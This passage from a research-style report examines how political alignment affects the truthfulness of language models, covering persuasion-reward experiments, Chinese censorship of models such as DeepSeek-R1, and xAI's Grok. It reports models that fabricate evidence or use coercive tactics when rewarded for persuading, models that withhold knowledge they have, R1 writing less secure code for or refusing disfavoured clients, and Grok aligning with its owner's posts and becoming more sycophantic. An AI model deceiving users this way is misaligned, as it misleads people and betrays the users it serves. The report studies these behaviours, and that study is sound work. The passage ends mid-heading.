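| Reward model added to Llama models | +2.3 points | Down 2.2 points |
| Llama models fine-tuned on persuasive conversations | +0.3 points (not significant) | Up 4.9 points |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | Down 12.5 points |
| Facts-and-evidence prompt, GPT-4o from March 2025 | Higher | 62%, against 78% with other prompts |
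| Facts-and-evidence prompt, GPT-4.5, second experiment | Higher | 56%, against 70% |
| Facts-and-evidence prompt, GPT-4.5, third experiment | Higher | 72%, against 82% |

OpenAI has not described how the training of the two versions of GPT-4o differed, so the 12.5-point fall may have had nothing to do with persuasion. The prompts are better evidence, because the researchers assigned them at random to the same models. The largest losses came from a prompt that asked for high-quality facts.

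Supervised fine-tuning on persuasive conversations made the Llama models more accurate, but not significantly more persuasive. Many of those conversations were with GPT-4o, a more accurate model, and the Llama models may have learned to imitate some of its behavior.

### Why more claims bring more errors

A model can become both more persuasive and less accurate by making more claims. Suppose it can produce eight solid facts that support its position. If it makes 25 claims, the other 17 will have to be weaker evidence, unreliable figures and fabrications. Each of them may still make the argument look stronger to someone who can't check it during the conversation.

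Hackenburg and colleagues' data fits this account. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten with other prompts. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for an estimated 44% of the differences in persuasion between experimental conditions.

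The researchers also looked at the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be the most persuasive. These contained an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conversations. That is about 6.6 false claims per conversation instead of 0.9, or roughly seven times as many, although the share of claims that were false was less than twice as high. About a third of the roughly 16.5 additional claims were false. This is a rough calculation, because the two groups used different mixes of models and prompts.

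False claims don't seem to have been more persuasive than true ones. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims weren't more persuasive. Telling the largest Llama model to use made-up information didn't make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

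If this is right, a developer could keep much of the persuasive effect by rewarding accurate claims and penalising false ones, as long as the model has enough good evidence. A position with little evidence would be harder to argue for honestly at length.

### When the reward changes the model

Reinforcement learning creates a stronger incentive because it changes the chatbot itself. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. A larger Qwen model acted as the juror and output a probability of convicting after each of three rounds. The reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for following the required format.

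These trials aren't political, but they make fabrications easy to detect because each case comes with a fixed list of evidence. Any factual claim the list doesn't support counts as a fabrication. With a sceptical juror who started at a 10% chance of convicting, 100 training steps raised the average gain from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller model and from 37 to 86 for the larger one. Fabrications rose from about one per case to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more in two tasks they hadn't trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

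Falsehood did seem to help in this experiment. After adjusting for the difficulty of each case, misrepresenting the evidence and inventing new evidence were among the tactics most closely associated with a larger rise in the juror's probability. Logical argument was also associated with larger rises. These results may conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues' because a language model playing a juror could be easier to fool than a person. The Qwen model that played the juror also identified the prosecutor's tactics, so its blind spots could have affected both measurements.

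Training also made the prosecutors worse at recognising their own fabrications. Wei and colleagues asked the models whether fabricated claims about the case were true, and later versions accepted more of the same claims than earlier versions did. Extra training on this task made recognition almost perfect, but the models still used about as many misleading or coercive tactics. A factual quiz could therefore overstate how truthful a partisan model will be when it argues for its side.

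Penalties worked better. When the researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of misleading or coercive tactic, both models used less than half as many of these tactics. But persuasion improved by only about 27% for one model and 26% for the other, compared with about 75% and 130% without penalties and with a simpler prompt. Coercive tactics fell more than misleading ones.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested an explicitly political reward. They had a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with about 8 billion parameters, write campaign statements from the biographies of real political candidates. Twenty simulated voters chose between two statements for the same candidate, and the researchers trained the model on the winning statement. In another version, the model also learned to predict the voters' comments.

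The trained models won 52% to 55% of contests against their original versions. GPT-4o, acting as judge, found disinformation in 5.7% of Qwen's statements before training and 7.0% or 7.2% afterwards, depending on the method. For Llama, the figure rose from 5.1% to 6.4% with both methods. These are relative increases of 22% to 27%, but only one or two more statements in every hundred.

The comparison has no control model, so fine-tuning itself could have caused part of the increase. The increase also wasn't universal. When El and Zou trained the models to write popular social media posts about news stories, disinformation almost tripled for Qwen but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for Llama.

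### Arguing for opposing candidates

Elections allow a comparison between sides because the same technology can argue for either candidate. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voters' preferences, in experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025 (summarised in Nature Asia, 2025). According to Science News, brief conversations moved potential voters in three countries towards the candidate they had liked less, even shortly before the 2024 American presidential election.

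404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports that in all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai point out that this happened even though the models had been told to remain truthful. They suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models "know".

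404 Media links the gap to evidence that right-leaning members of the public and party elites tend to share more inaccurate information online. A model that learned to argue for a candidate from such text could repeat its errors, as the persona explanation predicts. But the gap could also depend on the candidates. Someone defending a politician with a contradictory record has fewer helpful facts to use, whatever the politician's party. Three elections are too few to separate the effect of a party's usual arguments from the effect of its candidates' records.

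Either way, the gap appeared in models instructed to argue for a side. If it carries over to fine-tuning, a right-wing model rewarded for winning votes may start out less accurate than a left-wing model rewarded the same way. The reverse could be true on an issue where the left's usual arguments contain more errors.

### Stating a view or winning the argument

A developer who wants a partisan model could train it on short answers that state a position, give a few checked reasons and stop, instead of rewarding it for changing minds. This training wouldn't reward the model for piling up claims or inventing figures. The model could still pick up a partisan's errors along with the voice, as some of Graham and colleagues' copies seem to have done.

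Choosing supervised fine-tuning over reinforcement learning isn't enough to avoid that pressure. El and Zou's models learned by imitating example statements, but the examples were the ones simulated voters had preferred. A political organisation that trained a model on its most successful campaign messages would be selecting examples in a similar way. How the developer selects the examples probably matters more than the choice of training algorithm.

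A partisan reputation can also make accurate answers less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had GPT-4.1 talk to 2,144 Americans about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. A warning that the model was biased against the participant's party reduced the correction by 28%. An earlier version of the paper reports that 34% of participants without a warning completely reversed their view, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest warning. A model whose developer openly gives it a political side may therefore be less able to correct the other side's misconceptions, even if all its facts are right.

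That training a model to state a view is safer than training it to persuade is still an inference, because none of these experiments compared the two on the same partisan material. Researchers could test it by training one copy of a model on checked partisan answers, then training a second copy further with a reward for persuading people of the same positions. They would need to measure both the number and the percentage of false claims in each conversation, because a model that makes more claims can mislead people more even if its accuracy rate stays the same.

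## Government-directed alignment in Chinese models

Most of the partisan models described so far were each built for a single experiment. Chinese law requires developers to apply political alignment, which is training and filtering that keep a model's answers within political limits, and the models affected include some of the world's most capable. This alignment favours a government, so left–right lean scores are of little use. Researchers look instead at what the models refuse to answer, leave out or get wrong on subjects the Chinese authorities censor.

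### What the rules require

China issued its Interim Measures for generative AI in 2023. The Measures require models to uphold "core socialist values", and they ban content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*). Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. The regulator also audits models and can penalise companies.

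Technical standards test whether models follow these principles. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an article from CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, reports that a provider must submit 2,000 test questions covering political and other risks. The model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of them, either by refusing or by answering within approved limits. It may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions.

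A model can therefore pass without stating falsehoods, because it may refuse sensitive questions. But the cap on wrongful refusals makes blanket refusal risky, and a stock answer that repeats the official position would probably satisfy both requirements.

### Strong models without a control

Political alignment hasn't stopped Chinese models from competing. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) introduced a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that matched OpenAI's o1, then a leading model, in mathematics. The model also outperformed 96.3% of human participants on the programming site Codeforces. In July 2026, CEIAS reported that Chinese models performed well in coding, mathematics and reasoning.

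These results rule out a large, unavoidable loss of general capability, but not a small one. Researchers can't tell from R1's benchmark results whether it would have scored, say, two points higher without political training, because they have no copy of R1 without that training to compare it with.

Western models are a poor substitute for that copy, since they also differ in training data, size and intended users. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, many about events or people the government had censored. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of them, with DeepSeek at about 36%, while the other models refused less than 3%. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology or different customers can't fully explain it. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison doesn't prove that regulation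 caused the refusals.

The pretraining text may be part of the cause, because censorship has removed some subjects from the Chinese-language web. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. A model can evidently acquire some of the slant without being fine-tuned by a Chinese developer.

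General caution about politics is another possible cause. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, most of them Western, and concluded that most showed some political censorship. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) therefore compares how models handle 50 factual claims critical of China with how they handle other political material. For ten of 19 models, compliance dropped by less than 10 points on the China-critical claims. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with them (83%) than with benign claims (70%), which suggests broad caution rather than a China-specific filter.

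### Refusals, omissions and false statements

Political restrictions can lead a model to refuse a question, leave out important facts or state falsehoods, but only the falsehoods make it less truthful. Pan and Xu found all three. They rated about 22% of DeepSeek's responses as completely inaccurate, meaning that the key parts of the correct answer were missing, compared with 6% to 10% for the Western models they scored. Two of the other Chinese models were within the Western range, at about 8%. Some of the inaccurate responses disputed the question, some avoided the subject, and others made up information, such as a claim that Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Chinese winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, was a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

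A low refusal rate can be misleading because models can deflect a question without refusing it. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) finds that Chinese models often deflect political questions in Chinese by sending users to official channels or giving heavily qualified help. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) scores refusals separately from state-aligned framing for this reason. Its judges count an answer as state-aligned if it promotes the official account, even if it also includes accurate facts, so the framing score doesn't measure accuracy.

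### Two audits of DeepSeek-R1

R1 writes out its reasoning before it gives a final answer, so researchers can compare the two. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected questions on Chinese political subjects from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They removed any that three other models treated as unsafe, then kept the 10,030 that R1 censored. R1 skipped its reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3% of these cases, and openly refused in the other 2.7%.

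The researchers kept only censored questions in this collection, so it can't be used to measure how often R1 censors. To measure that, they wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored every question on 66 of the subjects and more than 90% of the questions on 86 of them. It showed no sign of censorship when they asked it to summarise or translate articles on sensitive subjects.

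Other Chinese models behaved very differently on the original 10,030 questions. DeepSeek's general-purpose model, V3, censored about 13%, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 questions. QwQ was much stricter on its official website than when the researchers ran it themselves, so some of the website's restrictions probably come from filters outside the model. Such filters block answers without damaging the model's knowledge or reasoning.

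In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked R1 to comment in Chinese on 646 topics from an archive of censored articles. R1 returned an error or a blank reply for 12 topics. For another 72, or about 11%, its reasoning mentioned the topic but its final answer contained none of the topic's keywords. Neither happened with 20 comparison topics unrelated to China.

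The two audits seem to disagree about how much R1 censors because they measured different things. Naseh and colleagues count a stock answer declaring that Taiwan belongs to China as censorship, but Qiu and colleagues' keyword rule does not, because the answer mentions Taiwan. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the earlier audit found more censorship because it used smaller models derived from R1, but that audit's high rates came from the full R1.

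Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to V3 and treated the reply as the answer R1 should have written. R1's answers lacked words such as "objective", "data" and "transparency" more often than V3's replies did, and sometimes used "innovation" and "enhance" more. This evidence is weaker because V3 itself censors some of these subjects. V3 might also have critiqued the reasoning instead of answering the question, which could explain why the missing words included "review", "suggestion" and "improve".

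### Knowledge withheld, lost or never learned

A model may give a false answer about the Tiananmen Square protests even though it still encodes the facts. Alternatively, later training may have erased them, or the pretraining text may never have included them.

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities on two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They chose 90 questions that one of the models usually answered badly and compiled more than 1,500 relevant facts. Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller model stated 26% of the facts correctly. After fine-tuning on general examples of honesty, it stated 73%. Those examples included nothing about the censored subjects, so the model must already have known the additional facts.

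The Qwen3 models could also recognise many of their own false answers. When the researchers presented the answers as another model's work and asked whether they were accurate, the models judged them almost as well as an uncensored model did. Techniques that needed no retraining also got more facts from newer and larger models, including MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, although no technique removed every falsehood.

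The smaller Qwen3 model therefore still had most of the knowledge that was missing from its answers, much as the Llama assistant that Tam studied kept partisan associations after neutrality training. The 27% of facts that it still didn't state may have been lost, never learned, or left out of its answers. A user who asks an ordinary question gets an equally wrong answer whatever the reason.

### Adding and removing censorship

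In a small controlled experiment, Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 1,000 reasoning examples, then trained other copies on the same examples plus up to 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. The copy trained on 30 of these answers gave censored responses to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. The next table shows accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and a broader mathematics test (MATH-500).

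| Censored answers added | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 16.7% | 41.9% | 84.6% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 41.9% | 81.0% |
| 2 | 20.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 23.0% | 46.0% | 82.2% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 44.9% | 81.0% |
| 20 | 16.7% | 43.0% | 82.8% |
| 30 | 20.0% | 43.4% | 81.2% |

The researchers describe performance as largely unaffected, which is fair for the first two tests. On MATH-500, though, all six censored copies scored below the control, by an average of 3.2 points. This could reflect a small real loss of ability, but it seems more likely that the control scored high by chance, because the gap was larger after training on one censored answer (3.6 points) than after training on 20 (1.8 points).

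The clearer side effects were that, as the number of Taiwan answers rose, the copies censored more questions on other sensitive Chinese subjects and answered more biology, chemistry and physics questions without reasoning first. Those answers weren't necessarily wrong, but skipping the reasoning could matter on harder problems.

The American AI search company Perplexity made *R1 1776* by retraining DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the original censored. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, human experts identified about 300 censored topics, and Perplexity trained the model on factual answers to 40,000 prompts about them. On a test of 1,000 prompts, the original model censored its answers to about 85%, while the retrained model censored none.

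Perplexity's benchmark table shows almost no change in general capability after retraining. Scores on MMLU, MATH-500 and the reading test DROP differed by a few tenths of a point. On AIME 2024, the retrained model scored 79.8% and the original R1 80.96%. This 1.16-point gap means very little, because each of the 30 AIME problems is worth 3.3 points and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives the original R1's score as 79.8%.

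R1's mathematics scores did not rise after this retraining, which suggests that censorship had not been holding them back in a way the retraining could undo. The original political training may still have harmed the model's mathematics. As Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, fine-tuning isn't a filter that a developer can take off, so any lasting damage would be present in both versions, and comparing them would not reveal it.

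Naseh and colleagues independently tested R1 1776 for factual accuracy. They asked it 600 sensitive questions and compared its answers with those they had obtained from the original R1 by changing the prompt. OpenAI's o3 judged the original more accurate 62.5% of the time, and GPT-4.1 58% of the time. In one published example, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests.

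That result suggests that a model can become more willing to answer without becoming more accurate. It doesn't show how many errors either version made, because the judges only picked the better of two answers. The researchers were also comparing Perplexity's model with their own method and relied on AI judges to check obscure facts.

### Answers about other countries

The most detailed evidence on newer models concerns spillover. In April 2026, CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries, on topics from cuisine to the treatment of political opposition, and handled Taiwan separately. Claude scored how far each answer replaced material about the country with material about China.

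When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 soon turned to China's commitment to peaceful development under the Communist Party. On sensitive topics, Kimi did this in about a third of its English answers and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter, whether or not the country in the question was friendly to China. Answers about food, geography and most economic subjects were usually unaffected, except when the question was about Taiwan.

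The table shows how often material about China substantially displaced the answer on the ten most affected topics.

| Model | Questions in English | Questions in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

GLM-5 would have looked almost unaffected in an English-only audit. Its spillover also differed greatly from Qwen 3.5's, even though both developers work under the same rules.

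CEIAS asked each question only once in each language and reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts. Some hosts may have added instructions, so the results may not reflect the models' training alone. The scores also measure displacement rather than factual errors, though a model that answers about China when asked about Australia still hasn't helped the user.

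### Code for politically sensitive clients

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, published by the American security company CrowdStrike in November 2025, claims that political alignment affects programming. CrowdStrike's researchers ran the full R1 on 50 coding tasks, without DeepSeek's app or external filters. They varied only a phrase describing the client, such as "for a financial institution" or "run by Uyghurs". They used 121 wordings and ran each task five times with each wording, so every model in the study received 30,250 prompts.

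An AI judge rated the security of the code, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a person had also rated. R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added phrase, close to the 16% that Lawfare reports for a Western open model. The rate was 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the increase is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points.

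The 27.2% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. Each wording produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs, about 20 more than the baseline rate would give. The Tibet wording also appears to have the highest rate of the 121, and chance could push the highest rate to about 25% even if none of the phrases had any effect. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant increases for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, but it doesn't give the combined rate for each group or say whether it corrected for testing so many phrases.

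The refusals are much harder to attribute to chance. R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always agreed. Before some of these refusals, R1 had already written a detailed plan for the code in its reasoning, so it was evidently able to do the work.

CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not deliberately train R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have led the model to associate these groups with bad qualities, and that this affected its work for them, as in emergent misalignment. The associations could also have come from pretraining text.

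One of CrowdStrike's results complicates the political explanation. A smaller Llama model trained on R1's outputs often showed even stronger effects on code than R1 did. Yet Naseh and colleagues found that the same model censored only 0.15% of the questions that R1 censored. Either the negative associations passed to the smaller model without the censorship, or something else made its code worse.

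CrowdStrike sells security products and has a commercial interest in making AI-written code look risky. This doesn't invalidate its test, but it makes independent replication more important. The account in Lawfare and the OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) relay CrowdStrike's work rather than replicate it. The OECD entry describes nearly twice as many flaws for some groups, a larger effect than CrowdStrike reported in November. It also lists Islamic State among those groups, and a model might hesitate to help a terrorist organisation for reasons unrelated to Chinese politics.

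Running the same prompts on R1 1776 would be a useful next step. If its code were equally insecure for Tibetan and other clients, the effect would probably be due to chance or prompt wording. If the gap remained only for groups the Chinese government disfavours, R1 1776 would have kept a bias that its answers to political questions no longer show.

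## "Truth-seeking" as a product claim and a procurement rule

Chinese regulators name the values a model must uphold. Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, promises that its chatbot Grok will seek the truth and take no side. Since 2025 the US government has asked much the same of companies that sell it language models.

### What the label promises

When xAI launched in 2023, it said its goal was to understand the true nature of the universe. When Musk presented Grok 3 in February 2025, he called it "maximally truth-seeking", even where the truth is politically incorrect. xAI then wrote truth-seeking into the system prompt for Grok 4, released that July. (A system prompt is text that a company places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user.) If a user asks a subjective political question and demands a particular format or a partisan reply, the prompt lets Grok ignore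 the demand and "pursue a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint".

"Truth-seeking" and "non-partisan" need different tests. Testing for truth-seeking requires a balanced set of checkable claims and a measure of calibration. Non-partisanship concerns values, and a tester could ask mirror-image questions about each party and compare the answers. The two goals can also conflict, since a model that presents both parties' figures as equally plausible when one figure is wrong is non-partisan but not truthful. For Grok, a tester could also check whether it contradicts Musk and his political allies when they are wrong.

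The same prompt instructs Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy and to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased. It has no similar warning about politicians or posts on X, Musk's social network, so the instruction about media could itself bias which sources Grok relies on.

Outsiders can't run the four-version comparison on Grok because they have no matched copies with and without political training, but they can check whether its answers have changed. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) ask a model the same questions repeatedly before and after a suspected change. They convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, average each batch and compute the cosine similarity of the two averages. Then they shuffle answers between the batches many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a similarity as low as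 the real one, they count the difference as a change.

With Grok 4 and a real system prompt, the method classified all 50 comparisons correctly, 37 with a changed prompt and 13 without. It detects that answers have changed, but not whether they moved left, right or further from the truth. It also can't distinguish a new prompt from new weights.

### Musk's plan to retrain on corrected text

In June 2025, Musk called one of Grok's answers a "major fail" and said Grok was parroting the legacy media. The answer, given to a user, was that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. A few days later, he said he would use the next Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then retrain on the result. He also asked X users for "divisive facts" to train on, by which he meant claims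 that were politically incorrect but true.

This plan would change the weights, and if the corrections favoured one political side, it would amount to ideological fine-tuning on a huge scale. Slocum and colleagues' experiments suggest it could work, at least for plausible claims that appear in many documents. A model that corrects its own training text would also tend to keep the errors it can't detect.

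Nobody outside the company can say how much of the plan it carried out. The model card for Grok 4 describes the training data only in broad categories, such as public web pages and internally generated text.

### The incidents of May and July 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok's account on X began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. Carrigan (2025) quotes a *Guardian* report in which Grok told users that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic, and that this conflicted with its design. Grok also cited a South African court ruling that called such claims imagined. Chatbots can invent plausible accounts of their own instructions, so the reply alone was weak evidence. But the next day xAI announced that someone had modified the bot's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.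 The company promised to publish its prompts, tighten its review of changes and monitor the bot around the clock.

The July incident was worse, and its causes are less clear. On 4 July, Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. Within two days, it told a user that Jewish executives still dominated the leadership of major Hollywood studios and that critics linked this to progressive content, as TechCrunch reported in *'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'*. Around the same time, xAI added an instruction to Grok's public prompt not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The company deleted posts and removed the instruction.

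On 12 July, xAI apologised and blamed an update from the night of 7 July, which had given the bot outdated instructions for 16 hours. The instructions described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and told it to be engaging and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

If these explanations are right, neither incident is evidence about ideological fine-tuning, because the weights did not change. Both are closer to role-play prompting. The July instructions described a kind of speaker, and Grok supplied opinions that were not in the instructions, much as the persona explanation predicts. The weights still matter, because they determine which opinions a model associates with that speaker.

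But xAI's account doesn't explain Grok's reply about Hollywood, which came before the update of 7 July. An earlier prompt, new weights or the posts Grok had found might have caused that reply. Poynter, a journalism institute, thought that Grok's training and the material it aggregates had probably both contributed to its offensive replies that month.

Users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. The published prompt contained no instruction to do this. On 15 July, xAI explained that Grok, reasoning that as an AI it had no opinion, had looked up what the company or Musk thought in order to align with them. The company responded by editing the prompt. A model that can identify its maker can therefore pick up its owner's views while answering, even without partisan training data.

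### Grok's lean from version to version

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) describes earlier measurements of Grok's politics as mixed. One study placed it with the left-leaning majority of models, while another found it was the only right-leaning model of eight. The studies used different tests and different versions of Grok, so the disagreement could reflect a real change in Grok, a difference in method, or both.

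In September 2025, the *New York Times* compared Grok's answers over time to 41 political questions written by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. It found that by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. xAI was editing Grok's prompt throughout those weeks, so the result can't show that training caused the shift.

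The newest test dates from October 2026, when Convovo, a research and design studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in almost 500 midterm races. Convovo told each model to name one candidate and not to hedge. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok named the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT named the Democrat in 97%. Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts, and GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican ones.

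Those percentages come from a forced choice through the developer interface. The consumer apps declined to answer, and OpenAI objected that the test does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Parikh replied that simple prompts could get round the apps' refusals and that the recommendations then largely matched, according to Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*. The Grok 4 prompt had explicitly allowed the chatbot to ignore such demands, but unfortunately nobody has published the same test with and without that line.

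Web search seems to account for much of the slant. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases without web access. When it had access, a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. Begeek adds that the researchers found extra, invisible instructions in some of Grok's requests. The slant could therefore come from the weights, those instructions, the search system or some combination.

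A recommendation to vote Republican or Democrat is also not a factual error. The test is strong evidence that neither model is non-partisan under pressure, but it doesn't measure whether Grok states more falsehoods than GPT.

### Grok as a fact-checker on X

Grok's public replies to other people's claims are better evidence about its accuracy. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand analysed 1,671,841 fact-check requests that X users made to Grok and Perplexity's bot between February and September 2025. People asking Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. But both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning accounts.

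This is the best evidence that Grok contradicts its owner's camp, and it comes from ordinary use rather than a few memorable replies. But it doesn't test whether Grok is even-handed, because users chose which posts to ask about, and members of both parties asked more often about Republicans' posts. If people mostly ask about a party's wildest claims, Grok will mark a high share of them false even if it is fair. Renault and colleagues note that professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters have found the same difference between the parties.

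The researchers also had human fact-checkers rate a sample of the posts. Their abstract gives results for 100 posts, while *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites figures from the same project for 188.

| Comparison | 100 posts | 188 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's bot and a human fact-checker | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Perplexity's bot and a human fact-checker | 57.7% | – |
| One human fact-checker and another | 64.0% | 59.3% |

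Grok's agreement rate of 55% to 58% isn't a measure of its accuracy, because the human fact-checkers agreed with one another only slightly more often. The gap between Grok and the humans was 1.4 points in the larger sample and a statistically significant 9.5 points in the smaller one. Versions of Grok accessed through the developer interface agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, so some of the bot's errors may come from how the company deploys it.

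Wack and Warren collected 47,899 more recent requests, from January and February 2026. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and rated 51.4% of them true, so it was not simply confirming or debunking whatever users showed it. When the researchers gave a sample to Perplexity's search model, its verdicts matched 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones, though two models can make the same mistake, especially if they use the same web pages. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, leaving readers very little to check.

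Averages like these hide poor performance on breaking news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts from June 2025 and found that Grok gave inaccurate and contradictory verdicts while AI-generated footage of fake strikes was spreading. Indicator, a publication about online deception, thinks Grok may be more right than wrong at scale but strongly advises against relying on it for a single fast-moving story or conflict image.

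This is partly because Grok relies on checking that people have already done. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found that Grok correctly debunked a claim about images of Jewish charity ambulances by citing Full Fact's own article, once that article was online. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a similar dependence on a Persian-language fact-checker, in a year that included the US-Israeli war with Iran. A search-based bot can look accurate because its sources are good, and it would become less accurate if those sources closed or if it were instructed to distrust them.

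Grok has corrected Musk directly in individual cases. After an immigration agent killed Renée Good in Minnesota in January 2026, Musk claimed that she had tried to run people over. A user asked Grok whether the video supported this. Mewayz's *AI could reverse social medias worst consequence*, a copy of a Vox article, describes Grok contradicting Musk and agreeing with mainstream news organisations and other chatbots. One reply can't establish how often Grok does this, but it shows that whatever xAI had done by then had not made Grok reliably defend its owner.

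### Hallucination scores without political content

xAI's own evidence on truthfulness is mostly about hallucination, the tendency of models to invent facts, and is not specifically political. When it launched Grok 4.1 in November 2025, xAI reported that 4.22% of the model's answers to a sample of real users' factual questions contained hallucinations, down from 12.09% for Grok 4 Fast. On FActScore, which asks for biographical facts about 500 people, the error rate fell from 9.89% to 2.97%.

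Honesty in the narrower sense did not improve. The model card for Grok 4.1 reports a dishonesty rate of 49% on the MASK honesty test for the version that reasons before answering, compared with 43% for Grok 4. It also reports that sycophancy rose from 7% to 19%. These results are also non-political, but they show that a model can invent fewer facts while becoming more willing to tell users what they want to hear.

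There is even less evidence about the current model. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), published on 21 September, presents the model as a tool for coding and knowledge work. It lists scores for programming, electrical engineering, legal work and clinical reasoning, but none for general factual accuracy, calibration or political neutrality. The phrase "truth-seeking" doesn't appear on the page. Grok 4.7 scored 56.7% on the clinical test, up from 48.5% for Grok 4.6 and a few points behind the leading competitors. Medical questions can overlap with political disputes, but the clinical test doesn't measure accuracy on crime figures or election claims.

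### Grokipedia

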